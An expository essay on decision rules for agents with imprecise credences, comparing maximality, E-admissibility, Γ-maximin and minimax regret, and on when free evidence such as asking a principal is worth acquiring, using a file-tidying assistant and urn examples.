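# Permissive Decision Rules under Imprecise Credence: When an Agent May Act without Asking First

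## Imprecise credences and the rules for choosing with them

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. In the standard version, the agent gives every relevant possibility one probability and takes the option that does best on average. Many philosophers, statisticians and economists instead model the agent as holding a set of probability functions, usually because its evidence doesn't single one out. Several rules proposed for such agents are permissive, meaning they often allow more than one option without ranking those options as equal.

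This raises a question about freely available evidence. Suppose a software assistant's principal (the person it acts for) has told it to tidy a project folder of old drafts. The assistant can delete the drafts, keep them, or move them to slow storage, where the principal could still retrieve them with some trouble. It doesn't know whether the principal wants them gone. It could first send a one-line message to ask. Sending the message has no downside, a reply would come in good time, and all three options would remain open. May the assistant go ahead without asking?

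Most people would tell an agent to ask before acting. An agent with one probability function has a well-known reason to ask, because free evidence never lowers its expected utility. Evidence is free if it arrives before the choice and changes neither the options nor the value of their outcomes. For an agent with many probability functions, whether to ask depends on its decision rule, and sometimes on seemingly minor details, such as whether it can toss a coin.

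### From one probability function to a set

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Let s be the state in which the principal wants the drafts gone. An option f yields a utility f(ω), a number for how good the outcome is, in each state ω. Its expected utility under a probability function p is the average of those utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

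Eₚ(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω), summing over the states ω.

Suppose deleting the drafts (option A) is worth 10 if s is true and 0 otherwise. Keeping them (option B) is worth 0 if s is true and 10 otherwise. Slow storage (option C) is a poor compromise, worth 4 either way. For an assistant with a credence of 0.6 in s, A has an expected value of 6 and the other options each have an expected value of 4, so it deletes the drafts.

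Suppose instead that the assistant's evidence leaves the matter more open. Its credal set, the set of probability functions that represents its credences, contains every function that gives s a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee, in which each member has a precise opinion and the agent's state of belief is the whole committee's. Option A now has an interval of expected utilities, from 3 to 7. Option B has the same interval, but its expected utility falls as A's rises, so the function that makes A worth 7 makes B worth 3. Option C stays at 4. Although the intervals of A and B match, they do not fully describe the agent's attitude, because they omit which functions favour which option.

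Learning works function by function. When a precise agent learns that E is true, it replaces p(X) with p(X | E), which is p(X and E) divided by p(E). An agent with a credal set P does this to every member that gave E a positive probability, and the results make up its new credal set:

P(· | E) = {p(· | E) : p ∈ P and p(E) > 0}.

This is generalised conditioning. Suppose a colleague of the principal guesses the principal's wishes correctly 80 per cent of the time, whatever those wishes are, and every function in the set agrees on this. The colleague guesses that the drafts can be deleted. The function that started at 0.3 moves to 0.24/0.38, about 0.63, and the one that started at 0.7 moves to 0.56/0.62, about 0.90. Deleting is now worth at least 6.3 under every function, while storage is still worth 4 and keeping is worth at most 3.7. The assistant's credence in s is still imprecise, but the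 imprecision no longer affects the choice. Evidence doesn't always help in this way, and in some cases the interval widens whichever answer arrives, which is called dilation.

### Why not settle on one number?

The usual argument for imprecise credences compares two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and the other has an unknown bias and has never been tossed. A precise agent will probably have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both, based on plentiful evidence for the tested coin and only on symmetry for the untested one. The philosopher James Joyce argues that this conflates the balance of the evidence (which way it leans) with its weight (how much of it there is). A credal set can represent the difference, with {0.5} for the tested coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the other. Adam Elga gives an example in which there isn't even a symmetry to base a credence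 on. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any particular credence that the next object will be toothpaste seems made up.

Defenders of precise credences have a decent reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. Conditional probabilities capture the difference in weight of evidence, because one more toss would change the agent's credence about the untested coin a lot and its credence about the tested coin very little. But this doesn't justify preferring to bet on the tested coin, which is a problem if one thinks that preference is reasonable. The width of the interval is also an imperfect measure of weight, since two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other supply plenty of evidence but may still leave the agent with a wide interval.

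We can study permissive rules without settling this dispute, as long as some agents have credal sets with more than one member, whether their reasons are good or bad.

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes an agent that has one credence but can't tell exactly what it is from an agent that hasn't settled on one. He calls the hidden credence "imprecise" and the unsettled agent's credences "indeterminate", though later writers mostly use "imprecise" for both. Levi and others designed their rules for the unsettled agent. An agent with a hidden credence has less freedom than it may seem to have, as option C will show.

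### The rules

Let O be the set of options and P the credal set. Nearly every rule requires at least that if some option g in O has higher expected utility than f under every function in P, the agent may not choose f. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues begin their comparison with this requirement in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*.

Maximality stops there:

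f is maximal if O contains no g such that Eₚ(g) > Eₚ(f) for every p in P.

The term comes from Amartya Sen's work on social choice, and the statistician Peter Walley adopted the rule for imprecise probabilities in his book of 1991. (Walley also strikes out any option that another one matches in every state and beats in some. No option in the assistant's case is of that kind.)

Levi's own rule, which he proposed in the 1970s, is E-admissibility, where the E stands for expectation:

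f is E-admissible if P contains some p such that Eₚ(f) ≥ Eₚ(g) for every g in O.

The two definitions differ only in the order of the quantifiers. Maximality requires f to do at least as well as each rival under some function, which may differ from rival to rival, while E-admissibility requires a single function under which f does at least as well as every rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, because if an option is best under p, no rival can beat it under every function. A maximal option may not be E-admissible, which is why Bradley, in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, describes Walley's rule, maximality, as the more permissive.

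Interval dominance is cruder. It excludes f only if some g has a lowest expected utility above the highest expected utility of f:

min Eₚ(g) > max Eₚ(f), where p ranges over P on each side separately.

Γ-maximin (Γ is an old statisticians' symbol for a set of probability functions) belongs to a different family. It ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over P and requires the option for which that number is highest. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin defended a rule of this kind in 1982, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it an axiomatic basis in 1989. Minimax regret, an idea usually credited to Leonard Savage, looks at shortfalls instead. The regret of f under p is the expected utility of the best option under p minus that of f, and the rule requires the option whose largest regret over P is smallest:

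minimise, over f in O, the largest value of [max Eₚ(g) − Eₚ(f)] as p ranges over P, where g is the best option under p.

Γ-maximin and minimax regret usually pick out one option, so they are not permissive in the way that maximality and E-admissibility are. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) points out that as P shrinks, the permissive rules can only drop options, while Γ-maximin can switch to an option it had rejected. If the assistant's interval for s narrows from [0.3, 0.7] to [0.55, 0.7], the lowest expected utility of deleting rises from 3 to 5.5. Γ-maximin then switches from storage to deleting, while maximality, which had permitted all three options, drops two of them.

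The standard test for irrational betting does not rule out Γ-maximin, maximality or E-admissibility. Schervish, Seidenfeld and their co-authors check all three rules for Dutch books, which are collections of bets that lose money however things turn out. Call a bet favourable if the rule requires it over no bet at all. If a collection of bets loses in every state, its expected value is negative under any p, so at least one bet in it has negative expected value under that p, and that bet is not favourable under any of the three rules.

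### What the rules do with A, B and C

Maximality permits all three of the assistant's options because no option has a rival that is better at every probability in the set. Deleting is better than keeping when s has probability 0.7 and worse when it has probability 0.3. Storage is better than deleting at 0.3, by 4 to 3, and better than keeping at 0.7 by the same margin.

E-admissibility rules out storage, which is worth 4, because at least one of deleting and keeping is worth 5 or more whatever the probability of s. Γ-maximin requires storage, because its worst case is 4, while the worst case for each of the others is 3. Minimax regret also requires storage. Deleting has a maximum regret of 4, under the probability function that makes keeping worth 7 and deleting worth 3, and keeping has the same maximum by symmetry. Storage is never more than 3 short of the best option. If regret is measured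 state by state before averaging, the maximum is 7 for deleting, 7 for keeping and 6 for storage, so the rule still requires storage.

Schervish and colleagues use a case with the same structure, with a sure payment of 0.4 and two opposite bets whose expected values run from 0.25 to 0.75. How much the rules disagree depends on the size of the sure payment. In the assistant's case, if storage were worth less than 3, every rule would exclude it, since deleting would beat it under every function. Above 7, every rule would require it. Between 5 and 7, both maximality and E-admissibility permit it. These two rules disagree only between 3 and 5, where storage is better than the worst case of gambling but is not the best option under any function in the set.

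Interval dominance gives the same verdict as maximality here, but it can rule out fewer options, as an example from Troffaes shows. A coin lands heads with a probability p somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Their expected values run from 1.12 to 2.80 and from about 0.93 to 2.78. These intervals overlap almost completely, so interval dominance keeps both bets. But for any given p, the first bet's expected value exceeds the second's by 0.3 − 0.4p, which is positive across the whole range, so maximality drops the second bet. In the full example, with six bets, interval dominance keeps five, maximality four and E-admissibility three. Γ-maximin selects only one, a sure payment of 2.35 that E-admissibility excludes.

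Troffaes proves that an option selected by Γ-maximin is always maximal, though it need not be E-admissible. The same is true of minimax regret, because an option with lower expected utility than one particular rival under every probability function in the set also has more regret than that rival under every function.

### Must an option be best under something?

Levi objects that maximality permits options like C. He compares two cases in which the agent has no idea how probable some event is, so its credence runs from 0 to 1. In the first, the agent may refuse to bet, for a payoff of 0, or take one of two gambles on opposite sides of the event, each of which wins 55 or loses 45. Refusing is never best, because at every probability one of the gambles has an expected value of at least 5. In the second, the gambles win 45 or lose 55, so refusing is best when the event's probability is close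 to a half. Levi thinks this difference should matter, but maximality permits all three options in both cases, because it rules out an option only when a single alternative is better at every probability.

A defender of E-admissibility can also appeal to an agent with a hidden credence, such as an assistant that cannot tell whether its credence in s is 0.4 or 0.6. The assistant still knows that storage is a mistake, because whatever that credence is, either deleting or keeping has an expected value of at least 5. E-admissibility requires an agent with an imprecise credence to reject storage for the same reason.

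One objection to E-admissibility is that it violates Sen's property γ, a consistency condition from the theory of choice under which an option that is permissible in each of several menus stays permissible in the menu that combines them. E-admissibility permits storage when the assistant's only other option is deleting, and also when its only other option is keeping, but it rules storage out when all three are available. Levi accepts the violation because he thinks some options aren't comparable and a choice between them does not reveal a ranking. A defender of maximality can reply that the assistant has to choose something, and that deleting and keeping each do worse than storage under some of its own probability functions, so E-admissibility forbids storage without identifying a better option.

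If the assistant can toss a coin, there is an answer.

### Coin flips, and when the two rules agree

Suppose the assistant deletes the drafts if a fair coin lands heads and keeps them if it lands tails. This plan is worth half of 10p plus half of 10(1 − p), where p is now the probability of s, which comes to 5 whatever p is. It beats storage under every function in the credal set, so maximality now excludes storage as well. A biased coin also works if it leads to deletion with a probability strictly between 0.25 and 0.75.

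| Rule | Permits from A, B, C | Permits from A, B, C and a fair coin flip between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | A, B, C | A, B, the flip |
| Maximality | A, B, C | A, B, the flip |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B, the flip |
| Γ-maximin | C | the flip |
| Minimax regret | C | the flip |

The flip is E-admissible only because flipping, deleting and keeping all have an expected utility of 5 when s has probability 0.5. Under every other probability function, either deleting or keeping is better than flipping.

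Walley proved the general result, and Schervish and colleagues prove it again in a slightly extended form. Maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options if the options are closed under randomisation, so that every probability mixture of available options is itself available, and if the credal set is convex and closed. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set includes its own boundary.)

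Suppose f is not best under any function in P. Then under each p some option beats f, by a margin that varies with p. If P is closed, the smallest such margin is above zero. By the minimax theorem from the theory of zero-sum games, some single mixture then beats f by at least that margin under every function in P. In the assistant's case, the smallest margin over storage is 1, at a probability of 0.5, and the coin flip beats storage by at least 1 under every function. So when mixtures are available, an option that fails Levi's test also fails Walley's.

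The theorem needs all of its conditions. The condition on the options is the easiest to leave out when quoting the theorem, and some papers do, as if a closed and convex credal set were enough. The assistant's original menu is a counterexample to that version, because [0.3, 0.7] is closed and convex and the rules still disagree about C.

The convexity of the credal set also matters. Suppose the set holds only two functions, one that gives s probability 0.3 and one that gives it 0.7. The fair coin flip is worth 5 under both, but under each, another option is worth 7, so the flip is not E-admissible. The flip is still maximal, because no mixture of deleting and keeping is worth more than 5 under both functions, since any gain under one is matched by an equal loss under the other.

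Schervish and colleagues use an example with three states to show why closure matters. One option pays 0.2 in every state, another pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the others, and the last pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2. Their credal set lacks part of its boundary, including the function (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), under which all three options have an expected value of exactly 0.2. The last option is not best under any function in the set, yet no mixture of the other two beats it under every function in the set. Adding (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to the set makes the last option E-admissible.

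None of these conditions is necessary when there are only two options, because doing at least as well as the only rival under some function is the same as being best under that function.

Whether mixtures are available depends on the agent's situation. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that they are. Levi replied that such decision problems are "the exception rather than the rule", and that if every mixture were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. A software assistant can easily draw a random number, which seems to favour Walley, but the flip is worth 5 only to an agent that goes through with it. If the coin lands on deletion, the assistant still faces deleting, keeping and storage with the same credal set, and maximality again permits storage. The coin removes C only if the agent treats the flip as binding, or if its mechanism carries out the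 result without giving it another chance to choose.

### Indifference, incomparability and prediction

An agent that is permitted to choose either of two options is not necessarily indifferent between them, though this is the most common misreading of "permitted". An indifferent agent has compared the options and found them equally good, while an agent that may choose either under maximality need not have found them equally good. The philosopher Mark Kaplan describes this as the difference between indifference and indecision, and a small improvement to one option tells them apart. Suppose deleting becomes worth 0.1 more in both states. A precise assistant with a credence of exactly 0.5 in s was indifferent between deleting and keeping, so it must now delete. The assistant with the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 may still keep the drafts, because under some of its functions keeping is worth 7 and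 deleting only 3.1. Deleting would win under every function only if the bonus exceeded 4.

The same test answers an objection from behaviourists, who say that an agent always chooses something and thereby reveals that it likes the chosen option at least as much as the rest. We can tell indifference from indecision by looking at a pattern of choices over slightly improved options, even though we can't do so from a single choice.

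Incomparability is closer to permission, but it is a relation between two options, whereas permission applies to one option given a whole menu. Under maximality, any two permitted options are incomparable or tied in some way, because neither beats the other on every credence function in the credal set. E-admissibility, however, can forbid an option that is incomparable with each alternative. For example, storage is incomparable with both deleting and keeping, but E-admissibility forbids it when both alternatives are on the menu.

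We also can't predict what an agent will do from what its decision rule permits. Two assistants could share a credal set, a utility function and a decision rule that permits both asking and not asking. Both would comply with the rule even if one always sent its principal the message and the other never did. Something other than the permissive rule has to determine what each assistant does, such as habit, training, or a further rule like Levi's security test or the economist Truman Bewley's rule of inertia. A proof that maximality permits an agent to ask, or to act without asking, therefore doesn't establish how likely the agent is to do either.

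A permissive rule doesn't determine which of the permitted options the agent will pick. Saying that it picks at random, with equal chances, adds a substantive assumption about the agent, and the resulting probabilities depend on how many similar options are available. Suppose maximality permits an assistant to delete a file, keep it or move it to a storage service. An assistant that picked this way would use storage a third of the time. If a second, equally good storage service were added, it would use storage half the time, although nothing about its beliefs or its principal's wishes had changed.

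## Why free evidence helps a precise agent and can trouble an imprecise one

The assistant with a single credence of 0.6 that its principal wants the drafts gone deletes them if it acts at once. If it could first hear the guess of the colleague who is right 80 per cent of the time, it could work out beforehand what the guess is worth. In the table below, each entry is the probability of a guess multiplied by the option's expected utility after that guess.

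| Option | Colleague guesses "delete" (probability 0.56) | Colleague guesses "keep" (probability 0.44) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 4.80 | 1.20 | 6 |
| Keep | 0.80 | 3.20 | 4 |
| Storage | 2.24 | 1.76 | 4 |

An assistant that doesn't listen has to choose one row, and the best row adds up to 6. If it listens first, it can take the best entry in each column, 4.8 from deleting and 3.2 from keeping, which adds up to 8. The difference of 2 is the value of information, which is the expected utility of choosing after learning minus the expected utility of choosing now.

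### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, a three-page note of 1967, that this difference is never negative. His agent has several options, numbered j, and several hypotheses Hᵢ, exactly one of which is true. It can run an experiment with possible results Eₖ, exactly one of which will occur. Let u(j, i) be the utility of option j if Hᵢ is true, and let

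f(j, k) = p(Eₖ) × Σ p(Hᵢ | Eₖ) u(j, i), summing over the hypotheses.

Each f(j, k) is an entry in a table like the one above. The two values to compare are:

choosing now: the maximum over j of Σₖ f(j, k)

learning first: Σₖ of the maximum over j of f(j, k).

To prove that the second is at least as large as the first, let j* be the option that is best now. In each column, the largest entry is at least as large as the entry for j*, because j* is one of the rows. Adding up the columns gives the result. An average of maxima is never lower than the maximum of the averages, as *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) puts it.

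The two values are equal when a single option is best whatever the agent learns. If the colleague were right only 55 per cent of the time, the assistant would delete the drafts after either guess, so the guess would neither help nor harm it.

The theorem is about expected value, so free evidence can still lead an agent to a worse choice in a particular case. The colleague may guess wrong and talk the assistant out of a deletion that the principal wanted. Good showed that, by the assistant's own probabilities, the expected gains from listening are at least as large as the expected losses from such cases.

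Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On that view both numbers are correct, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet using the second. Good answered that an agent that will act on its probabilities expects to do at least as well with more evidence.

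Several people had reached this or a similar result before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a two-page note, which Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931. Leonard Savage proved the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good acknowledged a debt to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's treatment of the value of sample information in their 1961 textbook.

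Ayer's puzzle was about using evidence one already has, whereas the theorem is most naturally about getting more. Good tried to apply the theorem to the puzzle by treating an agent's own records as an observation it has yet to make. Bradley and Steele think this confuses the maxim to use the evidence one has with the maxim to get more. Graves (1989) had already separated the two and written out the argument for the second, making its order in time explicit. An assistant deciding whether to send a message needs only the theorem about getting more evidence.

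### What the theorem assumes

The inequality holds for any table of numbers, so the theorem can fail to apply only if the table misdescribes the agent's situation.

The first assumption is that the agent maximises expected utility, both now and after learning. Without it, the agent might not take the best entry in each column. An agent with a credal set has no single table, which is why free evidence can trouble it.

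The agent must also be certain that it will update by conditioning. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent with doubts about this can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information. Suppose the assistant thinks it might take the colleague's guess backwards, keeping the drafts when the colleague says "delete" and deleting them when the colleague says "keep". If it did, listening would be worth 0.8 + 1.2 = 2. If the assistant gives this mistake a probability above one third, listening is worth less than 6 on average, so it does better not to listen. This agent is precise, and it avoids the evidence because it doesn't trust its future self.

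The possible pieces of evidence must form a partition, meaning that the agent will learn exactly one of them and no two can be true together. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng 2017) discusses the puzzle of the three prisoners, which shows what can go wrong without a partition. One of three condemned prisoners, chosen at random, will get parole. The first prisoner asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard names the second. If the first prisoner conditions on "the second will be executed", his chance of parole rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But it would also have risen to 1/2 if the guard had named the third, and no credence can be certain to rise. "The second will be executed" and "the third will be executed" don't form a partition, because both are true if the first prisoner gets parole. The prisoner actually learned that the guard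 named the second, and the guard's possible answers do form a partition. If the guard chooses at random when both of the others will be executed, the first prisoner's chance stays at 1/3.

Finally, learning must not change the options or the utilities of their outcomes. This excludes some evidence that seems free. Bradley and Steele imagine someone deciding between a walk and reading *Murder on the Orient Express*, when a friend offers to reveal who killed Mr Ratchett. Most people would refuse, and their refusal is consistent with Good's theorem, because knowing the murderer's name makes reading the novel a worse experience. The information lowers the utility of one of the options, so it isn't free in Good's sense, even though the friend charges nothing. The same is true of the details of one's own surprise party.

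Good's calculation also uses the same probabilities for the hypotheses whether or not the agent looks. In a game, having more information may leave a player worse off if the other players know about it and change their behaviour. A question that changed the principal's mind about the drafts would raise a similar problem.

Good's definition of free evidence refers only to the options and the utilities of their outcomes, so it applies to agents that follow very different decision rules. Bradley and Steele reject an alternative on which evidence is free only if an agent following the rule in question would not pay to avoid it. This would rescue every decision rule, but only by making it trivially true that no agent pays to avoid free evidence.

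### A bet where learning helps

Bradley and Steele illustrate the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and then draws a marble from it. The agent may bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white, or decline and get 0. Before deciding, it can find out which urn the coin selected.

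If the agent doesn't find out, black has a probability of 0.5 and the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so it bets. If it does find out, it bets on hearing "X" and wins 3, and it declines on hearing "Y" and gets 0. Each answer has a probability of 0.5, so the expected utility of finding out first is 1.5. Hearing "Y" lowers the agent's expected utility from 1 to 0 because the draw was unfavorable, but this doesn't mean the agent should have avoided finding out.

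Learning can still help when the urns are less extreme. If X has eight black marbles and Y has two, the bet is worth 2.2 after "X" and −0.2 after "Y". The agent again bets only after hearing "X", so learning is worth 1.1, compared with 1 for not learning. If X has seven black marbles and Y has three, the bet is worth 0.2 even after "Y". The agent then bets either way, so learning is worth 1, the same as not learning.

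### The same bet with unknown urns

Now suppose that the agent knows only that each urn holds ten marbles and that ten of the twenty are black. It has no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. Let b be the share of black marbles in X, so that the share in Y is 1 − b. The agent's credal set contains a function for every b from 0 to 1. (Strictly, b can only be a multiple of a tenth, but Bradley and Steele use the whole interval for convenience, and it makes no difference here.)

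Before the agent hears the name of the urn, its credence in black is precise, because the unknown shares cancel:

0.5 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b) = 0.5.

After the agent hears "X", its credence in black is b, and after it hears "Y", its credence in black is 1 − b. Either value could be anything from 0 to 1, so whichever name it hears, generalised conditioning takes it from a credence of exactly 0.5 to complete ignorance about the colour.

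Suppose this agent follows Γ-maximin, which compares only worst cases, and is a sophisticated chooser, meaning it treats its own later choices as facts to predict. It starts with the last decisions and works backwards.

1. If it doesn't learn, the bet is worth 1 under every function and declining is worth 0. It will bet.
2. If it hears "X", the bet is worth 4b − 1, which runs from −1 to 3. The worst case is −1, and declining is worth 0 for certain. It will decline.
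3. If it hears "Y", the bet is worth 3 − 4b, which also runs from −1 to 3. It will decline.
4. At the start, learning therefore leads to 0 whatever happens, while not learning is worth 1. It must refuse to learn.

If the agent must pay a fee δ to refuse, refusing is worth 1 − δ and learning is still worth 0. The agent will therefore pay any fee below 1 to avoid learning the name of an urn. Maximality, by contrast, permits the agent either to learn or to pay to avoid learning in this case.

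Good's theorem applies to each function in the credal set separately, which suggests an argument that learning must be at least as good as not learning after all. The table gives the numbers for three of the functions.

| Share of black in X | Bet without learning | Bet after "X" | Bet after "Y" | Learning, if this function alone guided the later choice | Learning, given that the agent will decline |
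|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the fifth column, learning is never worth less than 1, as the theorem says. But no single function guides the later choice. Bradley and Steele explain this with a committee of two. Mrs Black is sure that the black marbles are all in X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in Y. If either could place the bet alone, they would want to hear the name of the urn first. Mrs Black would then bet only if it was X, and Mr White only if it was Y. But both know that the committee will decide by Γ-maximin and will decline the bet whichever urn is named. They agree that learning the name would be best for either of them deciding alone, but that the committee shouldn't learn it.

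Hearing the name and then ignoring it would be worth 1 under every function, the same as not hearing it. But after hearing "X" the agent no longer wants to bet, and a sophisticated chooser doesn't assume that it will later do what it now wishes it would do. Bradley and Steele compare it to Odysseus, who would like to hear the sirens while standing free on the deck, but predicts that he would jump overboard and so has himself tied to the mast. An agent that could choose a whole plan and keep to it would have no reason to pay the fee.

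The agent can have this problem even if it knows something about the urns. Suppose it knows that each urn has between two and eight black marbles. The bet is then worth between −0.2 and 2.2 after either name, so the agent still declines and will still pay up to 1 not to hear the name. If it knows instead that each urn has between three and seven black marbles, the worst case is 0.2, so it bets whichever name it hears and won't pay anything to avoid hearing it. The change is oddly abrupt, since the worst-case loss that the agent avoids by declining in the first case is only 0.2.

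### Dilation

In the last two cases, the agent's credence in black gets less precise whichever name it hears. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) studied this phenomenon in general in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. Take a proposition A and a partition of possible evidence. The credal set gives A an interval from its lowest to its highest probability, and another such interval conditional on each piece of evidence. Dilation occurs if every conditional interval strictly contains the original one. The agent then knows in advance that its credence in A will become less precise.

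This can't happen with a single probability function. The probability of A is a weighted average of its probabilities conditional on each possible answer, so if one answer would raise it, another must lower it. The same is true of each function in a credal set. In the urn case, the function that makes black certain after "X" makes it impossible after "Y". The interval widens after both names because its upper and lower ends come from different functions.

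Evidence therefore dilates a credence only if it raises the probability under some function in the credal set and lowers it under another. The name "X" must do both to the probability of black for that interval to widen in both directions. The colleague's guess did not dilate the assistant's credence in s because "delete" raised the probability that the principal wanted the drafts gone under every function, so both ends of the interval moved up.

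*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007) repeats Peter Walley's example of dilation, which is simpler than the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way, from always matching it to never matching it. An agent's credence that the second toss lands heads is 1/2 at the start, but ranges from 0 to 1 once the agent has seen the first toss. The three prisoners problem is a milder case. If the first prisoner has no idea how the guard chooses when either name would be true, his chance of parole goes from exactly 1/3 to somewhere between 0 and 1/2, whichever name he hears.

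Gong and Meng credit Good with revealing dilation in 1974. Wasserman and Seidenfeld say in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994) that it conflicts with Ramsey and Good's result that free evidence is worth acquiring before a final decision. Dilation may or may not be a fault in itself, but it does not always affect a choice. When each urn has between three and seven black marbles, the agent's credence dilates from 0.5 to an interval from 0.3 to 0.7, but the bet is worth taking at every probability in that interval. Dilation causes trouble only when the interval extends below 0.25, the probability at which the bet breaks even.

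### Ignoring evidence and paying to avoid it

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld published a decision problem much like the unknown urns. Bradley and Steele credit them with showing that an imprecise agent may in effect pay to avoid free evidence. In *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004), Grünwald and Halpern had already found a large class of cases in which such an agent does well to ignore what it observes.

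In the opening example, a doctor has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. She knows how common each disease is. She then learns the patient's address, which may be correlated with the disease, but she has no idea how. Her credal set contains every joint distribution of address and disease that fits the known disease frequencies. The harm from a wrong treatment depends on the disease, not the address.

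Grünwald and Halpern prove that in cases of this kind, the doctor gets the best worst-case result by picking the treatment that was best before she learned the address. If she ignores the address, her expected loss is the same under every distribution in the set. One of those distributions makes address and disease independent, and under it no policy that uses the address can do better than the treatment that was already best. So no such policy can have a better worst case.

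By the standard it held before looking, an agent with imprecise credences can do worse by conditioning on free evidence than by ignoring it. Suppose it must predict whether a variable is 0 or 1, loses 1 for a wrong prediction, and knows that the value 1 has a probability of 1/3. If it ignores a second variable whose relation to the first is unknown, it predicts 0 and has an expected loss of 1/3. If it conditions on the second variable, its credence that the first is 1 dilates to the whole interval from 0 to 1. Minimising the worst-case expected loss then requires it to toss a fair coin, which has an expected loss of 1/2.

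Grünwald and Halpern make clear that the result has a narrow scope. If the doctor's credal set contained a single joint distribution, she should use the address. If she knew something about the correlation, whether it was best to ignore the address would depend on what she knew.

Grünwald and Halpern report that Seidenfeld (2004) distinguished two ways of applying the worst-case rule. On the local version, the agent looks first and then guards against the worst distribution conditional on what it saw. On the global version, it chooses a policy in advance for everything it might see and guards against the worst distribution for the whole policy. Seidenfeld pointed out that an agent following the local version would pay not to receive the information, and he took this as evidence that the local version is flawed. Grünwald and Halpern also prefer the global version, or ignoring the information,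 while the statistician Thomas Augustin found "sound arguments for both".

In their later paper, Grünwald and Halpern explain the difference with a bookie who picks a distribution from the credal set to hurt the agent. In the urn case, a bookie who must fill the urns before the coin toss can put the white marbles in the selected urn only by luck, while one who may wait until after the toss can always do so. The global version is the right defence against the first bookie, and the local version against the second. Learning the name of the urn can hurt the agent in the second game because the bookie learns it too and can make better use of it. This makes the Γ-maximin refusal easier to understand, but the justification is weak for most agents, since a fair coin and two sealed urns do not include such a bookie.

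### Information aversion and independence

The refusal is an instance of a more general problem. Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility, requires that an agent's preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed in the same way with a third. Let f, g and h be gambles, and let Z be an event with probability p. Under independence, the agent prefers f to g if and only if it prefers "f if Z, otherwise h" to "g if Z, otherwise h".

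Γ-maximin violates this axiom in the case of the unknown urns. Let Z be the event that the coin selects X. Let f be declining, g be betting on a draw from X, and h be betting on a draw from Y. The worst case for g is −1, so the agent prefers f. Mixing g with h gives "bet on either urn", which is worth 1 under every function. Mixing f with h gives "decline if X, bet if Y", which is worth half of 3 − 4b and can be as low as −0.5. The agent therefore prefers the mixture that contains g, although it prefers f to g. The uncertainty about the two bets cancels out in that mixture because one urn has whatever black marbles the other lacks.

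Any reversal of this kind can make a sophisticated agent avoid information. Bradley and Steele give the argument, following Seidenfeld (1988). Suppose that an agent prefers f to g but prefers "g if Z, otherwise h" to "f if Z, otherwise h", and that it can take one of two routes. On the first, it learns whether Z is true, then chooses between f and g if Z is true and receives h if not. On the second, it chooses between the two mixtures before learning whether Z is true. The agent predicts that it would choose f on the first route, so that route amounts to "f if Z, otherwise h". On the second route it can have "g if Z, otherwise h", which it strictly prefers. It would therefore pay at least a small amount to take the second route and choose without knowing whether Z is true. With the gambles from the urn case, it would pay anything up to 1.5.

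Economists and philosophers call this information aversion. Bradley and Steele cite Peter Wakker (1988) and Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009), as well as Seidenfeld, for the link between it and violations of independence. They read a theorem of Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton (1993) as showing that an imprecise agent cannot both keep a complete ranking of its options and avoid information aversion. One response is to give up imprecise credences, which Bradley and Steele regard as a last resort, though they note that Al-Najjar and Weinstein disagree.

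The other response is to give up the complete ranking, as maximality does. After the agent hears "X", betting is better than declining under some functions and worse under others, so maximality leaves the two unranked. It also leaves the two mixtures unranked, because "bet on either urn" is worth 2b − 0.5 more than "decline if X, bet if Y", which is negative when b is below 0.25 and positive when b is above 0.25. Mixing in the bet from Y reverses no preference, so Seidenfeld's argument gives an agent that follows maximality no reason to pay to remain ignorant.

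## When a permissive rule allows acting without free evidence

Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits an agent to learn free evidence before choosing, as it does in the urn case. Maximality may also permit the agent to choose without learning anything. On their account, it may even permit the agent to pay to stay ignorant, and in the urn case the agent may pay more than the bet is worth.

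### Predicting a choice that could go either way

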